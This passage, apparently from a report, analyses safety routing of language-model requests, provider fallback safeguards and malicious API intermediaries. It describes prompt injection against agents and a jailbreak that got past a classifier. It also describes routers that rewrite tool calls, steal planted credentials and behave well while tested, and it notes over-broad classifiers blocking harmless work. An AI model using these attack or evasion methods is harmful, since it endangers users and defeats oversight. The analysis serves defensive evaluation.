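The researchers distinguish utility (giving a correct and useful answer) from security (refusing a harmful request or resisting a malicious instruction). The best model and token budget differ between the two. Foundation-Sec-8B, Cisco's specialised security model, ranked first of the 12 models for security but ninth for utility. Qwen3-Coder-30B's utility score rose from 10.4% to 79.4% as its budget grew to about 4,000 tokens, but its security score peaked at 120 tokens, because a safe reply to a harmful request is often a short refusal.

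SCRouter makes its choice in four steps:

1. A small classifier reads the request and estimates the probability *w* that it is a security request.
2. For each of the 144 options, a second model estimates the probability that the answer will finish within the budget and how many tokens it will use.
3. Two further models predict the utility *U* and the security *S* of each option. Each makes one prediction for a finished answer and one for an answer cut off by the budget, then averages them using the probability from step 2. An unfinished answer is rarely useful, but it is often still safe.
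4. The router combines the two predictions, subtracts a penalty for cost, and picks the option with the highest score.

The combined quality of an option is:

*Q = (1 − w) × U + w × S*

The final score is (1 − μ) × *Q* − μ × *C*, where *C* is the expected cost and the operator sets μ to control how much cost matters.

Suppose two options cost the same. The first has a utility of 0.9 and a security of 0.5, and the second has the reverse. For a request with *w* = 0.1, the first option scores 0.86 and the second 0.54, so the router picks the more useful model. For a request with *w* = 0.9, the scores swap and the router picks the safer one. If the classifier mistakes a dangerous request for an ordinary one, the router will therefore choose the less safe model, even if all the other predictions are right.

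### What SCRouter gained

To test the router, the researchers built SCRouterBench, a set of 38,869 requests that they ran under all 144 options. About half are utility questions. The rest cover nine kinds of security, defined broadly to include harmful requests, prompt injection, stereotypes and privacy. Two of the nine, which make up about a fifth of the security requests, score models on correctly predicting a person's income or judging whether an act is wrong. A high security score therefore partly reflects accuracy on these tasks, not just harm prevented.

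The table compares the largest version of SCRouter with R2-Router and RADAR, two earlier routers that also choose a model and a budget. Results are averaged over a range of costs, on a scale where random choice scores 0 and an oracle, an imaginary router that always picks the best option, scores 100. The new sources are datasets that the routers had not seen in training.

| Requests | SCRouter | R2-Router | RADAR |
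|---|---|---|---|
| Utility, familiar sources | 52.9 | 49.4 | 44.9 |
| Security, familiar sources | 72.0 | 39.1 | 27.4 |
| Utility, new sources | 49.6 | 32.5 | 38.3 |
| Security, new sources | 47.3 | 0.3 | 19.9 |

Over all the familiar requests, SCRouter scored 60.9 and R2-Router, the best of the earlier routers, scored 48.0. Most of the gain came from security. Separating the utility and security predictions mattered most, since SCRouter's overall score fell by 11 points when the researchers merged the two models into one. It fell by 6.9 points when they replaced the estimated *w* with a fixed weight.

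The security score fell from 72.0 to 47.3 on new sources, which is a serious weakness for a safety tool. Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute much of the fall to the classifier in the first step. The classifier recognised 99.6% of security requests from familiar sources but only 74.2% from new ones, so the router treated about a quarter of the unfamiliar security requests as ordinary. Even the 99.6% may overstate how well the classifier detects security requests, because every dataset in the benchmark is labelled as either all utility or all security, and the classifier could do well just by recognising a dataset's style.

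The scores also don't show whether SCRouter does better than one well-chosen model and budget, which is the comparison that matters most to an operator. They show only that it does better than random choice and other routers. Suppose, leaving cost aside, that random choice handles 50% of requests safely, the best single model 80%, and an oracle 100%. Using the best single model for every request, whatever its content, would then close 60% of the gap between random choice and the oracle.

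A router can seem much more successful when compared with random choice than with the best single model. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) used the stricter comparison in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, testing eight small models on four sets of ordinary questions. The best router closed only 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap between the best single model and an oracle. Their study measured accuracy rather than harm.

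### Which single model is the fair comparison?

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, apply this test to safety. They argue that a router's result depends heavily on how the evaluator chooses the single model to compare it with.

A fair evaluator chooses the safest model on one set of requests and then measures its harm on another, because an operator also has to choose a model before seeing the requests it will handle. With hindsight, an evaluator can instead choose whichever model did best on the test requests. If model A was safest on every kind of request an operator had tested, but model B turns out to be safest on next month's, the hindsight comparison uses B even though the operator would have installed A.

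The hindsight model can never have a higher harm rate than the fair one, because the evaluator picks the lowest rate from a list that includes the fair choice. Therefore, only the size of the difference is informative.

To measure how much the choice of model matters, Bhatti and Vaddina used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public set of safety tests. They counted an answer as harmful if either of two automated judges did. Their router predicted from a request's text how likely each model was to give a harmful answer, and chose the model with the lowest predicted risk. They trained it on some categories of request and tested it on others, to imitate an operator facing a new kind of threat. The table shows average harm rates for randomly drawn pools of two, three and five models, and for the full pool.

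| Models available | One model, chosen fairly | Router | One model, chosen with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0% | 22.3% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 19.5% | 18.1% | 12.8% |
| 5 | 16.2% | 13.9% | 6.5% |
| 44 | 11.3% | 8.2% | 0% |

With five models, 1,000 harmful requests would produce about 162 harmful answers from the fairly chosen model, 139 from the router and 65 from the hindsight model. An evaluator could therefore report that the router cuts harmful answers by about 15% or more than doubles them, depending on which model it is compared with. With all 44 models, the comparison with the hindsight model is meaningless because in each test at least one model gave no harmful answers, and no router can improve on that.

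Choosing one good model reduces harm far more than adding the router does. In the same data, picking one of five models at random for each request gives a harm rate of about 33%. Using a fairly chosen single model halves that rate, and the router lowers it by only another 2.4 percentage points.

### Did the router really route?

Even those 2.4 points did not come from matching models to requests. The router's score for each model mixed two numbers, the model's predicted harm on the request and its average predicted harm over all requests:

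*score = λ × (harm on this request) + (1 − λ) × (average harm)*

The router judges each request individually when λ is 1 and gives every request to the same model when λ is 0. Bhatti and Vaddina chose the λ that worked best on the training categories, which was always 0 with five models. In 82% to 91% of the trials, the router used the same model as the fair baseline for every test request, so the median difference in harm between the two was zero. The average gain came from the remaining trials, where the router chose a different single model that turned out to be safer.

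Other studies have found that routers distinguish less finely between requests than their design suggests. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) found that cost routers increasingly choose the most expensive model when the budget allows, even when a cheaper one would perform equally well. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods and concluded that much of the benefit of routing may come from broad distinctions, such as telling mathematics from code.

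Bhatti and Vaddina's router did much better on familiar kinds of request. When they split the requests at random, so that every category could appear in both training and testing, the router sent different requests to different models. Its average harm rate was 1.5 to 3.6 points lower than even the hindsight model's. Choosing a model in hindsight also helped much less, by between 0.3 and 3.0 points. The router seems to have learned which models are weak on which categories, which helps only while the categories stay the same. SCRouter's classifier has a similar weakness on new sources.

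The exact figures are less certain than the general pattern. In the five-model case, the router's advantage over the fair baseline is 2.4 points if either judge's verdict counts, but only 0.6 points under the GPT judge alone. The advantage a single model gains from being chosen with hindsight also varies between datasets. With pools of two models and new categories, it was 4.5 points on the HELM requests but 0.5 or less on two larger sets, AIR-Bench and HarmBench. Li and colleagues' benchmark also chooses its single model with hindsight, but Bhatti and Vaddina reanalysed its published results for 20 models and found that this gave the single model no advantage.

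### A choice made before the threat arrives

The tests so far put the harmful content in the user's request, where a router can read it. An indirect prompt injection arrives later, so the router may miss it. In the shop example, the router may read only the customer's message and choose a model before the agent opens the attached document.

A router that chooses a model only at the start makes the same choice whether the document is clean or poisoned. It can favour a model that usually resists injections, but the operator could use that model for everyone. At most, the router can learn that certain kinds of task are riskier for certain models.

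Bhatti and Vaddina estimated the most that such a router could gain on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks while their tools return text with injected instructions. They considered a hypothetical router that picks the best model for each task based on how each model's whole run would end. Even this router reduced harm by at most two percentage points compared with a single fixed model.

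The limit is this low partly because the benchmark leaves little to improve. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did harm in only 0.2% of the scenarios used for the main comparison. When the researchers removed the strongest models from the pool, the possible gain rose to 5 points, and a real router achieved 2.9 of them but completed fewer tasks. They don't count this as evidence for routing because they had used the test results to choose which models to remove. The AgentDojo results therefore show that routing adds little when one model is clearly the safest, but they can't show what it would add among models with different weaknesses. The researchers call this the main gap in their evidence.

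The two-point limit also does not apply to a router that chooses a model again at each step, as the shop's may do. Such a router could read the injected text when the agent passes it to a model. Bhatti and Vaddina tested whether a classifier predicted harm better when it could read the injection. Its accuracy improved on familiar kinds of attack but not on new tasks or new kinds of attack.

Recordings of past runs are not enough to estimate the value of changing models partway through a task, because the new model may act differently from then on. *The Replay Gap* (2026) reports that after an early switch, the agent's next action differed from the original run in about three quarters of cases, compared with 6% to 35% when the run was repeated without a switch. Bhatti and Vaddina found no study that tested this kind of switching against an attack.

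Another option is to let the working model look for injections and, if it reports nothing suspicious, pass the task to a different model. Bhatti and Vaddina simulated this with recorded attacks hidden in agents' skill files, the instructions an agent loads for a particular job. The five models rarely reported an attack, so 94% to 98% of tasks went to the second model, and the system was about as safe as that model alone. An attacker who knew which model was working could also reduce the share of attacks that GPT-5.4 reported from 22.6% to 3.0% by choosing among published attack templates.

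### Do these results conflict?

SCRouter's large gains and the small ones in *False Floors* are mostly measurements of different things. SCRouter did better than other routers and random choice on a mixture of ordinary and security requests. *False Floors* examines whether a router causes less harm than a single fairly chosen model, and its main test contains only harmful requests.

A router can help when traffic includes both harmless and dangerous requests. If every request were dangerous, the operator could simply use the safest model. But most real traffic is harmless, and a very cautious model can refuse too much of it. In the HELM data, the model with the least harm refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the typical model. A router could send ordinary questions to a helpful model and dangerous ones to a cautious model, making the system more useful than the cautious model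 alone at a similar level of harm. SCRouter's design suits this purpose well, but its published scores don't show whether it succeeds.

In both studies, though, the router became much less reliable on unfamiliar requests. This matters more for safety than for cost, because a safety router is there partly to deal with attacks its designers did not foresee. A cost router that misjudges a new kind of question wastes a few cents or gives a worse answer.

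For a fair test, Bhatti and Vaddina recommend that evaluators say in advance which kinds of request they will hold back, choose the single-model baseline without looking at the test results, and report any hindsight comparison separately. They also ask evaluators to publish the outcome of every request so that others can check the comparison. Evaluators should also report refusals of harmless requests, because otherwise a system could score perfectly by refusing everything.

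SCRouterBench already has most of what such a test needs. It includes results for all 144 combinations of model and budget on every request, including those from the new sources. These results could be used to choose the best single combination on the training data and compare it with SCRouter on the new sources, without running any of the 12 models again.

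## How do AI companies use routing as a safeguard?

AI companies already route messages for safety, though with a simpler method than SCRouter's. When a safety classifier flags a message, a fixed rule determines which model takes over. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system in ChatGPT that moves emotionally sensitive messages to a model the company expects to handle them better. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, instead passes requests that could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon to a less capable model.

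The designs differ because they address different dangers. A careless reply to someone in acute distress can do harm whichever model writes it, so OpenAI wants the model that behaves best to respond. Anthropic is concerned about Fable 5's capabilities. If Fable 5 can find software flaws that other models miss, a weaker model is less useful to an attacker, even when it is willing to help. The cost routers in the earlier experiments increased harm by sending dangerous requests to weak models, but weak models could fulfil those requests.

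### OpenAI's switch for sensitive messages

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI chose reasoning models because, in its tests, they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

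By 28 September, OpenAI was testing the system, which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that day in a message that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reposted. ChatGPT decided whether to switch models for each message separately. If a message was sensitive or emotional, it might temporarily switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

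Turley was responding to what the message called "strong reactions" to answers from GPT-4o, an older model that users could still select. The message doesn't list the complaints, but users had reason to object, because the system overrode their choice of model and told them only if they asked. Someone who noticed a change of tone partway through a conversation but didn't ask about it could only guess the cause.

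In October 2025, OpenAI changed the routing so that sensitive messages from people using a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting would go to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, to get them help sooner (*Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI*, 2025). OpenAI said that mental-health experts had guided its updates. But the September announcement had justified the system by saying that reasoning models behaved better. The fast model had done much worse than the reasoning model in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, though those tests are weak evidence of how either model treats a person in crisis. Neither document reports how often the system missed real distress or mistook ordinary sadness for it, so outsiders can't judge which model was the better choice.

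The October document also describes routing by age. OpenAI sends users to a more protected version of ChatGPT if it identifies them as under 18 or cannot estimate their age with confidence. Adults in the latter group would be able to verify their age.

### How Fable 5 passes a request down

Anthropic released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted partners. Both products run the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so Fable's safeguards have to withhold abilities that the model has.

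The process has five steps, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for users, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers:

1. Safety classifiers check each request, and they go on checking while Fable writes its answer. They cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so text that the user never typed can trigger them.
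2. A classifier that flags something usually gives it a category. The main ones are offensive cybersecurity, biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models (the most advanced ones), and attempts to extract the model's private reasoning.
3. Fable stops, and the system issues a refusal signal. In the API, the interface through which developers' programs call the model, this is an ordinary successful response marked as a refusal, normally with the category and a short explanation.
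4. If fallback is on, the system runs the same request on an Opus model, from Anthropic's less capable line. Attempts to extract reasoning are an exception and get no answer from any model.
5. In the apps, the conversation then stays with Opus until the user selects Fable again. The flagged text may trigger another fallback if it is still part of the conversation.

Cybersecurity is the hardest category to define, because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic divides it into four groups. The classifiers should block the first two, which are prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that security professionals also do, such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). They allow many requests in the third group, lower-risk work such as looking for flaws that other models can already find, but block a large share as a precaution.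 The fourth group, harmless work such as debugging and installing patches, should pass, though the classifiers block some of it too.

Anthropic has since applied the same method to several newer models. The table shows which model takes over in each category, based on the Fable help page and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The newest model in the table is Fable 5.2, released in November 2026.

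| Model the user chose | Cybersecurity | Biology | Building frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback | No fallback |

The fallback model for biology has become stronger. At Fable's launch, flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8, and by August they went to Opus 5. Anthropic considers Opus 5 a safe enough fallback because it is less capable than Fable at long biological research tasks. Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5 in biology, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable's.

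### What a developer has to set up

The classifier check runs automatically everywhere, but the fallback to another model does not. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request moves to Opus unless the user has turned switching off, in which case the conversation pauses. A developer who calls Fable through the API gets only a refusal until they configure a fallback.

| Step | Anthropic's apps | API |
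|---|---|---|
| Classifier check | Automatic | Automatic |
| Fallback to another model | On by default | Off until the developer requests it |
| Choice of fallback model | Anthropic chooses | Anthropic's default for the category, or up to three permitted models that the developer names |
| Disclosure | A notice, and a label on the answer | A record in the response, which the developer may or may not show to users |
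| Later messages | Stay with the fallback model until the user switches back | Usually go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, if they also request fallback |

Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn developers in Anthropic's launch-day guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, that no account-wide setting turns on the fallback. Every request must ask for it, and features such as a retry button often build their own requests and leave it out. If the shop from the earlier example ran its triage agent and its refund agent on Fable, each agent's requests would have to ask for the fallback. A refusal would move only the agent that received it to the fallback model, so the two agents might finish the job on different models.

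Anthropic's fallback also doesn't handle ordinary failures such as overload. If Fable is overloaded, the developer gets an error and needs a gateway or other code to try another model. If Fable refuses a request and the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets Fable's refusal. A shop with heavy traffic could therefore see more refusals on busy days.

### The price of a wide margin

Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to flag requests that are probably harmless, a range it calls a safety margin. Classifiers make mistakes, and a request that narrowly evades them is more likely to be harmless when the margin is wide. The margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, which may get a low-risk request through without reaching the abilities that Anthropic most wants to protect. Fable 5 had a much wider margin than any earlier Anthropic model.

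Anthropic said at launch that at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without a fallback, as Fortune (2026) reported, but the burden of fallbacks was very uneven. Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its report *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), so a biologist could have met a fallback in nearly every session while a tax lawyer never saw one.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable and Mythos, after researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged a larger number of harmless requests than before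 during routine coding and debugging.

The new classifier may have added little security. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 also answers the requests that Fable's cyber classifier blocks, so the switch would do little to stop users from finding those particular vulnerabilities. The stronger argument for the new classifier is that it keeps users further from capabilities that only Fable has.

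In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology margin. With advice from internal and external experts, it rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests and dual-use research. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school-level biology now mostly stay with Fable, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

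The 85% figure also shows how broad the original classifier was. Of every 100 biology requests that once fell back, Fable now answers about 85, and Anthropic presumably considers nearly all of those acceptable. The figure doesn't show how many of the other 15 are legitimate, or whether the new classifier misses more dangerous requests than the old one did. Anthropic says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content.

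The cyber classifiers improved later and by a smaller amount. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The founder of a routing company told Axios that the interventions were one reason the company's customers wanted to rely less on Claude.

Some false alarms also cost users money. Anthropic did not originally charge for a request that its classifiers blocked before Fable had written anything. According to the *Claude Platform release notes*, it has charged for these blocks since 24 September if they are for biology, frontier-model development or reasoning extraction. Anthropic wants to make probing the safeguards at scale expensive, and says that false alarms are rare in these categories. A legitimate user whom the biology classifier flags by mistake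 now pays for both the blocked request and the answer from Opus.

### Limits that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, which limited how well it answered requests for help building frontier language models, such as designing a distributed training system. Anthropic did not send these requests to Opus or notify users when this happened. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage describing the safeguard from the model's 319-page system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

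That is three requests in 10,000, but users couldn't know whether theirs were affected. A researcher who received a poor answer couldn't tell whether Fable lacked the skill or Anthropic had held it back. Some AI researchers objected to the restriction itself as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, wrote on X that the leading lab should stop using its own best model for frontier AI work and let everyone else use it.

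Anthropic ended the secrecy within two days and apologised. Flagged requests of this kind would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, by frb, reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it had hidden the limits. Anthropic said that people can probe a safeguard they can see, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false alarms. It warned that making this safeguard visible would cause more false alarms until its classifiers improved.

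Anthropic was right to accept this trade-off. When a false alarm comes with a notice, the user gets a somewhat worse answer but can complain or use another product. A hidden limit can lead a researcher to draw wrong conclusions from work that they believe Fable did properly. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

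### Which model answered?

Even with notices, establishing afterwards which model did what takes some care. The model a program requests may not be the one that answers, so a company that logs only its requests will record Opus's work as Fable's. When Fable is flagged partway through a streamed answer, Opus continues from the text already on the screen, so a single reply comes from two models.

Each response from Anthropic's API names the model that produced it and lists every attempt, and a marker in the text shows where one model took over from another. Later messages that go straight to the fallback model have no marker, because no model refused anything on those turns. A developer who searches the logs for markers will therefore find the first switch but not the later messages that the fallback model answered. To find those, developers have to read the list of attempts.

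Refusals can also go unnoticed, because they arrive as successful responses and monitoring software that counts errors misses them. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alert for any gap between the two counts.

An auditor will also want to know why the model changed. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes evaluation software called Inspect. Its documentation, UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, warns that when a fallback model serves a request, Anthropic's API does not report the category of the original refusal. An auditor could see that Opus had replaced Fable without learning whether the classifier had flagged the request for malware, a pathogen or an attempt to build a rival model.

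Anthropic's current guide contradicts this. It shows the category inside the marker that records the switch, whereas the marker in the launch-day guide gave only the names of the two models. UK AISI may be describing an earlier version of the feature. UK AISI also lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5, while Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 5 as well. Anthropic seems to have closed most of the gap, but the category can still be blank. Later messages that go straight to Opus also have no marker, so the auditor must trace the conversation back to the original refusal.

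These details affect test results. Suppose an evaluator gives Fable 100 cybersecurity tasks, the classifiers flag 20, and Fable solves 80% of the rest. Without a fallback, Inspect's normal scoring would usually count the 20 refusals as failures, giving a score of 64%. With a fallback to a model that solves half of the flagged tasks, the score would be 74%. Inspect can record every fallback or stop with an error when a model refuses, but the evaluator has to turn these options on.

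Anthropic's default setting also creates a problem for a company that must approve each model before use, because Anthropic can change the recommended fallback without any change to the company's code and does not publish the full list of defaults. The company can avoid this by naming its fallback models explicitly, but it then has to keep its own list up to date.

### What OpenAI does about suspected cyber misuse

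OpenAI has also sent suspicious requests to a less capable model. Its *Cyber Safety* describes the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from earlier in 2026 and the first OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Automated monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2. API logs showed which model answered, and OpenAI was adding notices to its coding tools.

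The checks applied mostly to whole accounts, so a developer whom the monitors flagged by mistake could lose access to the better model for later work too. Developers could regain access by joining a program called Trusted Access, which individuals did by verifying their identity. OpenAI planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases.

With GPT-5.6, in June 2026, OpenAI let the user decide whether to switch models. The system held a suspicious request for an extra safety check, and the user could either wait or, where the product offered it, retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI promised that this control would not change models without telling the user. A later version of OpenAI's help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentions the retry option. It says that an answer continues if it passes the check and may otherwise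 be withheld.

OpenAI's API rules from November 2026 don't describe any rerouting either. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a developer whose traffic looks suspicious may receive an error or temporarily lose access to the model. The suspension can cover the developer's whole organisation unless the developer gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each end user. Under the same rules, Codex, OpenAI's coding product, has different safeguards, which could include rerouting.

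OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September, so that it can make the model refuse more requests when a user appears high-risk. This lets OpenAI restrict some users without an awkward switch to another model in the middle of a task. But it makes auditing harder in one respect, because a log of model names won't show that Astra behaved differently with different users.

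Both companies also restrict access according to who the user is. Anthropic reserves its Mythos models for organisations it has verified, and OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. This helps because a security tester and a criminal may send the same request, and no classifier can tell from the text alone who sent it or whether the target's owner has agreed.

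### Is a weaker answer better than a refusal?

Anthropic's main argument for fallback is that users would much rather have an answer from Opus than none at all, as Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes from the launch announcement. Fallback also changes how cautious a company can afford to be. Suppose the possible outcomes have these values, with Fable's abilities making it ten times as dangerous as Opus:

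| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Fable answers | +10 | −1,000 |
| Opus answers | +8 | −100 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |

If the only alternative to Fable is a refusal, the company should refuse once the chance that a request is harmful exceeds 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1%. If Opus is available, the company should switch to it once that chance exceeds 2 ÷ 902, or about 0.2%, because a false alarm then loses 2 points instead of 10. It should refuse only when the chance exceeds 8 ÷ 108, or about 7.4%.

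Fallback therefore justifies a wide safety margin, since a much weaker suspicion is enough reason to reroute a request than to refuse it. But fallback is also more lenient with requests in the middle of the risk range. If a request had a 5% chance of being harmful, a policy of plain refusal would reject it, while fallback would send it to Opus for an answer.

Anthropic doesn't apply the upper cut-off to cybersecurity. Even a request for malware can go to Opus 4.8, whose training and safeguards have to stop it. For clearly harmful requests, the system's safety therefore depends on how well the fallback model refuses, as with the cost routers. A plain refusal would be safer in these cases and would be only a small inconvenience to legitimate users.

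The thresholds also depend on how much less dangerous the fallback model is. If Opus were half as dangerous as Fable, the company should refuse outright above about 1.6%, and fallback would be the best choice in only a narrow range. Anthropic has to recheck that gap each time it switches to a stronger fallback model, such as when it moved biology requests from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

Refusing makes much less sense in OpenAI's sensitive conversations, because someone in acute distress needs a reply. A blocked message could leave them worse off than a clumsy answer. Routing suits these conversations well, provided the new model handles them better and the user can see that the model has changed.

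## What can a service between the application and the model do?

Each response from Anthropic's API includes the name of the model that wrote it. An application that reaches the API through another service receives only what that service passes on. The service could change the model's name, the text or a tool call, and the application would have no way to detect the change.

Encryption doesn't stop a gateway or third-party API router from reading the traffic between an application and a model provider. An application that connects directly to the provider has a single encrypted connection to it. If the developer enters the address of one of these services instead, the encrypted connection ends there. The service decrypts the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider, and the answer returns the same way. Outsiders can't read either connection, but the service has everything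 in plain text, including the developer's instructions, the files the agent has read and any passwords in them.

A request may pass through several such services in a row. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a summary of research on API routers, gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller buys from an aggregator, which sends the request through OpenRouter to the company that runs the model. Each intermediary can read and alter the traffic, but the developer chose only the reseller and can't see the others.

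### How an altered tool call reaches the agent

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's response into the text that a person reads and the fields that the harness acts on, such as the name and arguments of a tool call. Before running a tool call, the harness checks that it has the right format but not who wrote it.

Suppose the shop's refund agent reaches its model through an API router. The model outputs a request for a $40 refund, and the router changes the amount to $400. The harness receives a well-formed request and pays out $400. A guardrail that compares each refund with the original charge would catch this, because it relies on the shop's own records. A model that resists jailbreaks and injections would not help, because the model's original request was correct.

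Luo and colleagues tested this with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, by altering tool calls in an intermediary they ran themselves. On a benchmark of agents in ten roles, the attack success rate was 89.1%, compared with 42.6% for malicious instructions in the prompt. The researchers note that the two rates are not directly comparable, because malicious instructions work only if the model follows them, while an intermediary alters the tool call after the model has finished.

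The change can also be hard to spot afterwards. In a second experiment, the intermediary inserted a security weakness into solutions to programming problems. Of the solutions that passed the public tests, 99.7% contained the weakness, because those tests check only whether code works, not whether it is secure.

Many applications allow this arrangement. Among the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, Luo and colleagues found 25 in which a custom address would make sense, and 23 of those accepted one or let users supply their own key. These figures don't show how many people use an intermediary, and the sample probably over-represents applications that support one, because it came from OpenRouter's customers.

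### What 428 API routers did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, looked for API routers that tamper with traffic. They bought access to 28 routers from sellers on Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

According to Crosley's summary, the researchers opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent in an isolated environment. The agent worked on realistic programming tasks and ran every tool call that came back, while the researchers watched for unexpected changes to files, running programs and network traffic. They also sent planted secrets through the routers, including the key to a cryptocurrency wallet and access credentials for Amazon's cloud service that would reveal any later use.

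| What the router did | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took the planted cryptocurrency | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50. At most 27 of the 428 routers, or about 6%, were seen doing any of these things, since some routers may appear in the table twice. But the true number could be higher, because a router that copies a password and never uses it leaves no trace.

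A short trial also can't show that a router is safe, because a router can behave well while someone is testing it. Two of the free routers hid their attacks. One made no attacks during the first 50 requests, and the other attacked only certain kinds of programming project, and only when the agent ran commands without asking its user for approval.

The study can't show whether paid routers are safer than free ones. One bad router among the 28 paid ones is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%, which includes the 2% found among free routers.

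The study by Liu and colleagues shows even less about mainstream services, because it did not test OpenRouter, LiteLLM or the large cloud companies' services. Its sample came mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free routers ran on one of two open-source templates. An established company has contracts and a reputation to protect, so it seems much less likely to steal from its customers, but it has the same technical ability to read and change their traffic.

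### The decoy study

An honest router can also put its users at risk if it passes their traffic to an insecure supplier. Liu and colleagues studied this risk separately, using decoys.

First, the researchers leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups where router operators gather. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. The traffic included more than seven Codex sessions, and the researchers could read all of it. They couldn't always tell whether a router operator or someone else had used the key.

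The researchers then set up decoy forwarding services with known flaws or weak passwords and waited for others to find them. Router operators or other intermediaries began to send real users' traffic through the decoys, which handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of the sessions (91%), the agent was already running commands without asking for approval, so an attacker who controlled the decoys could have changed a command and expected it to run.

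The 440 Codex sessions show that a user can lose control of an agent to someone they have never heard of. The sessions are not a representative sample of Codex users, because they came from people whose traffic ended up at an insecure service, and such people may be less careful than most.

### Paying for one model and getting another

Some resellers appear to replace the model itself. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access to well-known models without saying where they get it. Many customers live in countries where the official provider doesn't sell, or can't afford its prices. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four had closed by the time they wrote the paper.

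Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of the questions in a medical exam correctly through the official API. In detailed tests of three of the most popular services, what was supposedly the same model scored about 37%.

They also compared the answers' style with a library of "fingerprints" from known models. Of the 24 model offerings they checked, 11 failed this test and another three differed substantially from the official model. Fingerprinting gives only a probable match, and a badly run service could score poorly without swapping models, so the results are strong evidence of substitution in some cases but not proof. They also cover only three of the 17 services.

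Harmfulness scores measured through the resellers were sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high, so safety researchers cannot predict the direction of the error. Published safety results obtained through one of these services may therefore describe a different model.

### Four coding agents behind a hostile router

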